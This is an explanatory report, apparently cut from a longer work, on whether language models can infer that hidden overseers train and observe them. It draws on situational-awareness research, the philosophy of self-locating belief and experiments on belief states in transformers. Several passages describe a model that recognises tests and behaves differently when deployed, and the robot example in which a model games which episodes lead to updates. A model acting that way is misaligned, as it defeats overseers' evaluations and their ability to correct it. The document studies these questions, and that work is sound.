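# When a Learned Predictor Infers That Hidden Agents Train and Observe It

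## What the question asks, and where the evidence could come from

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. People choose the texts it learns from, people and programs score what it writes, and developers watch how it behaves before and after release. The network cannot observe any of this directly. It receives inputs, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The question is whether such a network can infer that hidden agents train and observe it, and what it would take for that inference to affect its behaviour. Statistics, the philosophy of science and experiments on language models are all relevant to the answer.

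The question matters in practice because developers judge a model's safety largely by its behaviour in tests. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues warned in *Taken out of context* (2023) that a model that recognised a test could pass it and then behave differently in use.

In this report, a predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities to its next input. An overseer is any person or process that selects the predictor's data, scores its outputs or watches its behaviour.

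### The stages of training

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, summed over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one it gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over very large bodies of text and produces a base model. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use. The loss formula contains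 only text and weights, with no term for whoever collected the text, so in pretraining an overseer can influence the model only through the choice of $x$.

Later stages bring in judgements of quality. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on demonstrations, such as instructions paired with good answers. Preference optimisation then uses comparisons between answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as follows. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, humans rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. An algorithm then adjusts the language model, now called a policy and written $\pi$, to maximise

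$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term penalises drift from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with a probability that depends only on the difference between their rewards. From that assumption and the objective above, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives a loss that fits the policy to the comparisons directly. Nobody observes $r$ in either method. It stands for the judge's taste, and the only evidence about it is the judge's choices.

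In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome of each attempt, for instance by running the code a model wrote, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, stresses that RL can reinforce only attempts the model already makes. RL can therefore strengthen reasoning about overseers only if the model sometimes reasons about them already.

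Real pipelines don't always follow this sequence. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning or agent work, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production teams keep revising their preference data, reward models and safety policies. A predictor that modelled its overseers would therefore be modelling something that changes during training.

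### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis "hidden agents are training and observing me" combines three claims: an agent exists, it observes the system, and it changes the system. These claims don't always hold together. A curator who picked texts for pretraining is an agent and has shaped the model, but may never have read its output. Staff who read a sample of conversations after release observe the model but may not change it. A program that runs tests on submitted code and passes the result to an optimiser both observes and changes the model, but it isn't an agent in any ordinary sense, although agents wrote it.

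The claims also need different evidence. Selection that is better explained by a purpose than by a blind filter would support the claim that there is an agent. Observation requires that something downstream depends on the system's output, as a user's reply depends on the answer before it. Showing that the system has changed requires comparing it at two times.

Ordinary training does little to distinguish between the claims. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes the reward process as a chain: something records the behaviour, an evaluation assigns a reward, a computer stores the reward, and the algorithm uses it to update the weights. Doing well at one link goes so closely with doing well at the others that Carlsmith mostly treats them as one. A model could therefore represent any one link, or none, and score the same in training. The differences would show only when some links occur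 without others, for example when someone records the behaviour but never scores it.

### Four levels, and one coding task

Suppose developers train a model to write programs. A prompt gives two sample tests and asks for a function that sorts records by date. After the model submits its code, a separate program runs twenty more tests that the prompt never mentions, and the reward is the share of those twenty that the code passes. "The model has worked out that it is being graded" could mean any of four things here.

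1. Tracking: the system's states track the effects of oversight. The hidden tests have often included empty lists and malformed dates, so past updates favoured code that handles them. An engineer could learn something about the tests by studying the model's habits.
2. General knowledge: the system knows that overseers of AI systems exist. Asked how companies train coding models, it answers that they often score submissions on tests which the model cannot see.
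3. Self-location: the system takes itself to be their object. While working on this task, it represents this very submission as bound for hidden tests.
4. Use: the system lets that conclusion affect its choice of outputs. It handles empty lists because a grader would probably check them, and would have left them out for a user whose records it took to be tidy.

A habit left by past updates and a deliberate guess about the grader can produce the same code, so the code alone does not reveal the level. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to keep the task fixed and vary what the model believes about the grading.

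A model can reach one level without reaching the next. A base model may have read a great deal about hidden tests without ever having faced one, which gives it general knowledge but no tracking of that kind of oversight. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and write what it would have written anyway. A level does not always require the one before it either, since use may need very little knowledge about oneself. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably achieve its goals better if it performs well according to the training signal.

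Tracking on its own is common, and one case is unusually well documented because the developers of the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) released its data and checkpoints from every stage of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in the version with seven billion weights, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user has said, more than doubled after DPO and persisted through the RL that followed. Part of the DPO data consisted of 125,000 pairs in which the answer from a large model always counted as better than the answer from a much smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs that another language model had judged. How the developers picked winners thus affected the model's behaviour even where no judge had compared the two answers, but nothing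 in the result suggests that the model represents a selector.

### Where the evidence can sit

Evidence about overseers can reach a predictor's computation from three places.

The current input is everything in the prompt and the exchange so far, including instructions from the developer and the output of tools. In the coding task, it might include a folder with a revealing name or a request too neat to come from a real customer.

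The written record is what a model has learned from texts about AI development, such as papers, code, and news reports. A model that uses this knowledge when it isn't in the prompt is doing out-of-context reasoning, which Berglund and colleagues define as recalling facts learned in training and using them at test time, even though the prompt is not directly related to them.

Another possible source of evidence is regularities in the weights that no text describes, such as the habit of handling empty lists. The weights also encode the written record, but the model learned it as statements about the world and can retrieve it as such. To learn from a habit, a model would have to detect it in itself, recognize that it differs from what human programmers usually do, and infer what sort of process would cause the difference. This requires a degree of access to its own dispositions that a network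 may not have.

Updates themselves are missing from this list. Within a single episode, meaning here one attempt at a task or one conversation, the weights normally stay fixed. The score comes after the attempt, and only then does the algorithm act. In a simplified form with one update per attempt,

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\, g(\tau_k, R_k)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the record of attempt $k$, $R_k$ its score, $g$ the direction in which the algorithm moves the weights and $\eta$ the size of the step. What the model does in attempt $k$ depends on $\theta_k$, on that attempt's inputs and on chance. The score is not among them. By attempt $k+1$ it has had its effect, but only inside $\theta_{k+1}$, and the model has no copy of $\theta_k$ with which to compare. Training therefore does not feel like anything from within an episode, in the plain sense that no event in the episode corresponds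 to it. Of the three claims, "it changes me" is the one that a model cannot check by watching. It has to rest on the written record, on an inference from its own habits, or on something in the input, such as a log of earlier scores.

A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), which Carlsmith reproduces, illustrates this point. A robot wants to reach place B, but its trainers reward it for reaching place A. They update its weights after each of two training episodes, but not after the three that follow. The robot can best achieve its own goal by going to A at first and B later, but it can follow that plan only if it knows that updates exist and which episodes they follow. The example assumes it has this knowledge. In real deployment, the boundary between training and deployment would also be less clear, since Carlsmith expects developers to keep sampling conversations, scoring them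 and updating the model after release.

### Situational awareness and self-locating knowledge

Writers on AI risk discuss most of this as situational awareness. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra used the term for a cluster of skills: making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped one, and knowing one's position relative to actors who may have power over one. Cotra placed these skills on a spectrum, with video game characters at the bottom. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could state facts about language models but often failed to use them, for example to predict text describing its own architecture. Laboratory mice have some conception of humans but none of science, dogs know that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren reason about their teachers. Cotra expected a future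 model trained on human feedback to go well beyond the schoolchildren because it would have so many clues. Its raters' judgements would carry information about what raters want and what they overlook, it could read about machine learning, and its developers would probably tell it outright what it was.

In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) took the term "situational awareness" from Cotra and narrowed it to the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to one's own context and applying it. Ngo is concerned that whatever mechanism lets a model pick out useful facts about itself, such as which steps of a plan it can carry out, will probably also pick out "the reward the human supervisor will assign for this episode". A later version of the paper, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), adds that the ability can be tested behaviourally and should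 not be confused with awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word.

Berglund and colleagues gave the definition that many later papers adopt. A model is situationally aware if

- (i) it knows, in technical detail, the full process by which people develop models like it;
- (ii) it can recognise which stage of that process it is currently in, wherever the stages differ enough to tell apart;
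- (iii) its knowledge under (i) and (ii) is self-locating.

Self-locating knowledge is knowledge that a general description applies to oneself, here and now. Berglund and colleagues illustrate it by imagining that the actor Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He will not look for the pills until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) traces the idea chiefly to the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis. Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one god throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which of the two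 he is. If this case is possible, general knowledge is not enough for self-location, however complete it is. A model could be trained on everything ever written about the training of language models and still not infer that it is one.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever dispute this conclusion, holding that self-locating beliefs contribute nothing to explaining action. When a man's trousers catch fire, he drops and rolls while his friend does not. On their account, the two may share every relevant belief and desire, and they act differently because only the man on fire can directly make his body roll. Applied to a language model, the argument would be that a system that believes "model M is under test" and favours high scores for M does not also need to believe that it is M, because it can only produce M's outputs. A reply in the encyclopedia is that even if some agents could act without self-locating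 attitudes, human beings may be built so that they cannot act intentionally without them. Whether language models are built the same way is a question for experiment.

The definition has a weakness of its own, which appears when Berglund and colleagues formalise it. They count a model as knowing a proposition if it answers "yes" to every way of asking whether the proposition is true. Clause (iii) then requires that if the model knows that output $\hat{y}$ would earn the highest reward for input $x$, it outputs $\hat{y}$. They do not claim that this is an especially good formalisation, and it does not separate self-location from the use a model makes of it. A model that recognised a test but answered as it would have answered a customer could fail the condition, even if its knowledge was complete. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, likewise explains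 the move from third-party to first-party understanding in terms of a model's capacity to behave differently when it is itself being evaluated.

The behavioural account of knowledge is also problematic. Researchers still rely on the second clause. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for instance, has models judge from cues in a text which stage of development it belongs to. But a model that answers "yes, this is a test" when asked may not have registered the fact during the task, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the experimental literature, rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted for a related reason. A model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised the benchmark, and it may describe its own behaviour by repeating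 a learned template. In both cases, general knowledge and tracking would be enough to produce the answer that researchers had taken for self-location.

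## What accurate prediction determines about hidden causes

Tracking, the lowest of the four levels, requires only that the predictor have a state that varies with the effects of oversight. Training on prediction alone could produce such a state if having it lowered the loss.

### A rater who is strict or lenient

Suppose a predictor reads a series of marks from a rater it never observes. Each mark is 1 for "fault found" or 0 for "no fault". The rater is either strict, giving a 1 with probability 0.8, or lenient, giving a 1 with probability 0.2. Between marks, the rater switches state with probability 0.1. This is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step.

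Before any marks arrive, the predictor gives each state probability 0.5. The probability of a 1 is then also 0.5, and the expected cost of the first mark is 1 bit. (Bits measure the same loss as before, with logarithms to base 2.) Now suppose the first mark is a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rater was strict rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

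The rater may have switched since the first mark, so the probability of "strict" for the next mark is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The next mark is then a 1 with probability $0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.644$, and the expected log loss is about 0.94 bits. If the first mark had been a 0, the next would be a 0 with the same probability, and the expected loss would be the same. A predictor that ignored the first mark would have an expected loss of 1 bit on the second.

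If the second mark is also a 1, the probability of "strict" rises to about 0.84 and the expected log loss on the third mark falls to 0.88 bits. If the second mark is a 0, the two marks nearly cancel out and the expected loss returns almost to 1 bit. Even a predictor given the state that produced the last mark would have an expected loss of 0.83 bits, because it could not predict switches or remove the rater's inconsistency. In this example, information about the rater can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 0.17 bits per mark.

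The number that the predictor revises here is its belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating it when a symbol $x$ arrives:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, and the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator rescales the result so that it sums to 1. For the rater and a mark of 1,

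$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplication takes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.37, 0.13), and rescaling gives (0.74, 0.26), as before. The belief state is also compact. Twenty marks can form more than a million sequences, but the predictor needs only one number from the one that occurred.

Either of two changes to the example would make this number useless. If the rater switched with probability 0.5, the last mark would carry no information about the next, and the loss would be 1 bit per mark whatever the predictor remembered. If the rater were always strict, a fixed estimate of 0.8 would give the lowest possible average loss, 0.72 bits per mark, and remembering earlier marks would not reduce it. A belief about a hidden cause lowers the loss only when the cause varies and each of its states lasts long enough for past observations to help predict the next one.

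The example also assumes that the predictor reads the marks, whereas in RLHF it does not read the scores. The example therefore applies to overseers whose effects appear in the input, such as a moderator who deletes some forum posts, a user who replies to an answer, or a grader whose earlier scores are in a log.

### The same predictions without a rater

Nothing in the arithmetic is specific to rating. If the two states were overcast and clear weather and a 1 meant rain, every probability would stay the same. It is even possible to do without the states. Let $q$ be the current probability that the next mark is a 1. Substituting the belief out of the equations leaves two rules:

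$$q \to 0.9 - \frac{0.128}{q} \ \text{ after a 1}, \qquad q \to 0.1 + \frac{0.128}{1-q} \ \text{ after a 0}$$

If $q$ starts at 0.5, two 1s in a row raise it to 0.644 and then to 0.701. Bayes' rule gives the same values, and the two methods agree on every possible sequence. The rules contain no rater, strictness or other hidden state. A training algorithm that measures only predictions cannot favour the Bayesian over the two rules, or an explanation based on the rater over one based on the weather. Philosophers call theories that agree on every observation empirically equivalent, and they disagree about whether there could be good reason to believe one over another.

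A network that followed the two rules would still be tracking the rater, because an engineer who knew how the marks were produced could compute the belief in "strict" as $(q - 0.2)/0.6$, although the engineer, not the network, would be supplying that interpretation.

In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) treats a summary of the past as sufficient for predicting the next token if the correct probabilities depend on the past only through that summary. A sufficient summary remains sufficient after an invertible linear recoding, provided the readout changes to match. A network that merges two pasts requiring different predictions incurs a loss that Hong can calculate exactly, while merging pasts that require the same next-token prediction adds no loss. Hong also shows that a perfect next-token predictor can contain additional internal state that its output layer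 does not use. A network with low loss may therefore represent only the effects of its overseers, or a great deal more about them.

### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Statisticians ask how much freedom of this kind is left when the data are unlimited. A model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

$$p_\theta = p_{\tilde\theta} \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta \sim \tilde\theta$$

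This means that if two parameter settings produce the same distribution of data, they differ only in ways that are harmless under the relation. In the rater example, swapping the labels "strict" and "lenient", along with their probabilities, is one harmless change. An identifiability theorem establishes more when the relation is narrower. If making the same predictions were enough for equivalence, every model would be identifiable and the theorem would establish nothing.

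Independent component analysis tries to recover independent hidden sources from observations that mix them, such as two speakers' voices from two microphone recordings. If the mixing may be any nonlinear function, even unlimited recordings do not determine the sources. The proof starts by stretching or squeezing each source until it follows a standard normal distribution, which is possible for any continuous quantity. The joint density of the transformed sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ then depends only on $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin, so rotating the pair by any angle produces two new variables that are also independent and normal. Each new variable generally blends both original sources, but with a suitably altered mixing function, the new pair produces exactly the same observations.

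Auxiliary information can remove this ambiguity. Suppose that every observation comes with a label, such as the day of the recording, and that the variances of the two sources, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, change differently from day to day. After a rotation by an angle $\varphi$, the covariance of the new variables within one day has the size

$$|\sin\varphi \cos\varphi\,(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)|$$

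This is zero on days when the variances are equal, but not on other days, unless the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. The blended variables are therefore not independent on those other days, so the data rule them out. Theorems in the field extend this idea beyond rotations. They show that if the label changes the distributions of the sources in enough different ways, the sources can be recovered up to their order and a separate distortion of each.

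For language models, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, prove a result about the form that most networks give to their last step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The network computes a vector $f(x)$ from the context $x$ and has a vector $g(y)$ for every candidate token $y$, while $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two networks use vectors of the same length and assign the same probabilities in every context. Suppose also that one of them meets a diversity condition, meaning that its context vectors span the space and so do the differences between its token vectors. Then the two networks' context vectors, $f(x)$ and $\tilde f(x)$, are related by $f(x) = M\tilde f(x)$, with the same invertible matrix $M$ for all contexts, so their representations differ only by a linear change of coordinates. Roeder and colleagues showed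 this in earlier work. Marconato and colleagues drop both the diversity condition and the requirement that the vectors have equal length. They show that the linear relation still holds for the part of each representation that affects the output, but the rest may differ arbitrarily.

Trained networks meet the premises only roughly. They have limited capacity and may not reach the best solution, and the formula gives every string of tokens some probability, even strings that never occur in real text. The proof also has a more basic limitation for this question, because it assumes nothing about unobserved variables. It compares two predictors with each other, not with the process that produced the text. Two networks that predict the rater's marks equally well would have linearly related representations, but the same would hold if something other than a rater had produced the marks.

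Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do include the hidden causes. In their model, a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context and the next token:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c)$$

They prove that the representation a network learns from next-token prediction is then approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

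The brackets contain the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts given the context, and $A$ and $b$ are a fixed matrix and vector. So the representation is close to a linear function of the belief state over concepts.

The proof requires the diversity condition, which Liu and colleagues trace to nonlinear independent component analysis. It also requires that the context and the next token together nearly determine which concepts produced them, and that replacing one reference token with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, given either the token alone or the token and its context. As indirect evidence that real models behave this way, Liu and colleagues compared two directions in the Pythia and LLaMA-2 models for each of 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one concept: the difference between the paired representations, and the direction that a linear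 classifier used to tell them apart. As the theory predicts, the two directions largely matched when they came from the same concept but not when they came from different concepts.

The second assumption would often fail for an overseer. A sentence and its next word may make the topic obvious, but they seldom reveal whose taste led to the sentence's inclusion in the training data. Because the assumption concerns all the concepts jointly, uncertainty about even one is enough to weaken the approximation. In general, the matrix $A$ also can't be inverted to recover the full belief state, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a model's representation typically has a few thousand numbers. The theorem relates a network's representation to the hidden causes in an assumed model. It doesn't establish that the network separates those causes from one another, or that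 only those causes could have produced the text.

### An overseer who never changes

An overseer who is the same throughout the data adds a further difficulty, because theorems for recovering hidden causes rely on variation. For example, a curator might remove every insult from every document before training. Independent component analysis with labels assumes that the distribution of the source shifts with a label, such as the day, website or author. That assumption fails here because the curator is the same for all of them.

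The diversity condition for next-token predictors can still hold, because other differences between texts can span the space. But the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ from which the theorem starts already reflect the curator's influence. In the concept model, one could add the curator to the list as a concept with a single possible value. Its probability would be 1 in every context, and the other probabilities and the learned representation would not change. The theorem holds whether or not the list includes the curator.

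A predictor trained on such data would learn that insults are rare. It could learn this without inferring either that someone removed the insults or that these writers do not insult each other, and both explanations lead to the same predictions. If the data instead come from two forums with different moderators, and nothing in the text names the forum, the first few posts give evidence of which moderator was at work. That evidence helps to predict the later posts, just as the rater's early marks help to predict later ones.

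Real overseers change during training, but a change helps a predictor in this way only if it affects the input. If the weights just adapt to each new reward model in turn, no single context contains the contrast between them.

### Belief states in trained networks

The theorems concern ideal predictors with unlimited data, so experiments are needed to tell whether real networks compute anything like a belief state. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models they had specified. One of these, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer would visit form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. When they fitted a linear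 map from it to the triangle, the fractal appeared in the mapped activations.

A flexible enough fit might have produced the pattern on its own, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the map to one-fifth of the data, it still worked on the other four-fifths. The pattern sharpened gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the mapped points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

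Mess3's belief states closely match its next-symbol probabilities, so a network that stored only its next prediction could produce the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next symbol, although they were spread over several layers and had largely disappeared by the last one. A network might similarly represent differences between overseers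 before those differences affect the text.

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) later found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention in a one-layer network instead approximates the belief by adding up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with more distant symbols counting for less. In the rater example, this formula gives a belief in "strict" of 0.93 after two 1s, where Bayes' rule gives 0.84. After three 1s it gives a value above 1, which can't be a probability. In the networks that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, the activations after attention formed a different fractal from the ideal one, and the next part of the layer transformed it into approximately the right shape.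 Training determined the result, and the architecture influenced how the network reached it.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden states and looked for beliefs about them. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, asked what happens when there is no finite set of hidden states to find. They trained networks on a four-symbol process that a single qubit (the smallest unit of quantum memory) can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. Although the data were ordinary strings of symbols and the networks ran on ordinary computers, the activations mapped linearly onto the states of the qubit and fitted a classical approximation of the process much less well. For a second process, which no finite quantum system can generate, the activations likewise mapped linearly onto the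 states of the smallest adequate model and fitted a classical approximation much less well. Across both processes and two types of network, the similarities between pairs of representations matched those of the smallest adequate model with R² values of at least 0.99, against 0.36 to 0.56 for the classical approximations.

The experiment contained no qubit for these networks to discover. Riechers and colleagues explain the result by noting that many different mechanisms can generate exactly the same process, but the geometry of the smallest sufficient set of beliefs about the future depends only on the process and is unique up to a linear transformation. A network learns only from the process, so its activations may match beliefs about a generator's hidden states simply because those beliefs are a convenient way to describe the possible futures. On this account, finding the rater's belief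 state in a network would show that the network had learned how the marks behave, but not whether it represented them as coming from a rater.

A network's representation of an overseer would be easier to isolate, and perhaps easier for the network to reuse, if it were separate from the representations of everything else that affects the text. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that transformers tend to represent independent processes separately. They ran five independent hidden processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs a single token, so nothing in the 432 resulting tokens revealed that there were five processes. Tracking every joint combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes ten. The trained networks used about ten and kept each process in its own subspace, at right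 angles to the others. When the processes were not fully separable, networks still began with separate representations, which made them less accurate, and added dimensions only as training continued. An overseer's strictness might get its own subspace if it varied independently of topic and author. If strict overseers mostly handled medical texts, strictness would be harder to separate from topic.

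All of this evidence comes from artificial symbol sequences. The closest test to a hidden overseer of real text is *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026). Jerpelea had an existing language model, Gemma-2-2B, write ordinary-looking documents while steering it by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations, which shifts what it writes. Exactly one of eight unrelated directions was active at each token. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million weights from scratch on 400,000 of these documents. This transformer had no access to Gemma-2-2B or to the record of which direction had been active.

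The influence was faint. Jerpelea estimates that each token carried between 0.05 and 0.1 nats of evidence about the active direction, or roughly 0.07 to 0.14 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for the first mark in the rater example. The new network still tracked the active direction. A probe, here a linear map from the network's activations to the ideal belief state, reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction at 58 percent of positions. Guessing would succeed at 12.5 percent, and an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up, including the first model's probabilities, would succeed at 76 percent.

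Two control networks help to interpret these figures. The first was trained on unsteered text. A probe on it matched the belief state poorly but still predicted the direction better than chance, because Jerpelea had taken the eight directions from features that ordinary text also contains. The second was trained on text in which the active direction could switch to any of the other seven. It reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents and did as well as the main network before the first switch, where knowing the pattern of switches doesn't help. The main network did better after that point, which suggests that it had learned the ring as well as the eight influences. Jerpelea did not alter the belief inside the network to see whether its predictions changed, so the evidence is correlational.

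Something outside the text influenced the choice of words, and a network that saw only the words learned to represent which influence was active. This is tracking in the first-level sense. The result gives no evidence that the network represented a person or program steering the text, and such a representation would not have helped it predict the text.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. Because this hidden cause is well known, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) could test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits also infers the force. They simulated ten million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had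 an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. If it already represented the quantities in Newton's theory, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system, they supplied one percent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best summarised the network's outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. For one sample of solar systems, the program found $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, and for each of the four other samples it found a different nonsensical formula. It found the correct law every time from the outputs of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search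 method was not at fault.

Part of the failure may come from the data. In Newton's theory, a planet's own mass cancels out of its motion around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. The recorded positions therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass, although the force depends on it. Better learning would not fix this lack of identifiability. But it can't explain the whole failure, because some of the formulas also left out the distance to the sun, which can be calculated directly from the recorded positions.

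*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, attributes much of the trouble to how they encoded space. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. The trained network had learned only a blurred map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as a few fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have computed forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, which kept small errors from building up.

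With these changes, what the network represented depended on how many earlier positions it received. When it received 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it received only two, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough in principle, because Newton's law determines the next position from the current and previous ones. Both networks had learned from the same kind of orbits, but the one that represented ellipses predicted more accurately over long ranges, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise.

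Prediction here favoured whatever summary worked best with the available history. For a long history, that was a description of the visible path rather than the hidden cause. *From Kepler to Newton* speculates that a force-based model would do better in situations unlike its training data. Under oversight, a model with a long record of grades might also predict the next grade from patterns in that record. Representing what the grader wants would become useful mainly when the grader met a kind of work the record did not cover.

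Vafa and colleagues also used the board game Othello to study what a network might rely on instead of the true state. They trained networks on the moves from millions of games, and the networks' top predictions were almost always legal. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. On other new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. Similarly, a predictor might treat two graders with different aims alike if they had so far given identical marks.

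This seems to conflict with the three-bit process of Shai and colleagues, where a network distinguished states that called for the same next-symbol prediction. But the two studies differ in both domain and method. A probe shows what an observer can extract from a network's activations, while the Othello tests measure what the network relies on when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues note that many different descriptions of the world may be recoverable from the same activations, and that a probe cannot show which one the network uses. So even if a probe recovered an overseer's state, the network might not use that information in a new task.

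## When an unseen agent is the best explanation

A rater and the weather could produce exactly the same marks, so predicting the marks accurately gives a reasoner no grounds for choosing between them. Many philosophers hold that the reasoner can choose whichever better explains the marks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes a walker who finds what looks like a picture of Winston Churchill in the sand. Although an ant could have traced the same lines by accident, the walker concludes that somebody drew them, because an unseen artist would explain the picture much better.

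### Forming a hypothesis and accepting it

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined "abduction" for an earlier step in this kind of reasoning. In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that a certain hypothesis, if true, would make the fact unsurprising, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. Testing comes afterwards. Peirce also held that abduction is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Harry Frankfurt objected that the hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of it beforehand. The schema may help someone decide which ideas to test, but it doesn't explain where the idea of an unseen artist comes from. A predictor that never forms the hypothesis of an overseer can't accept it, however well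 it would explain the data.

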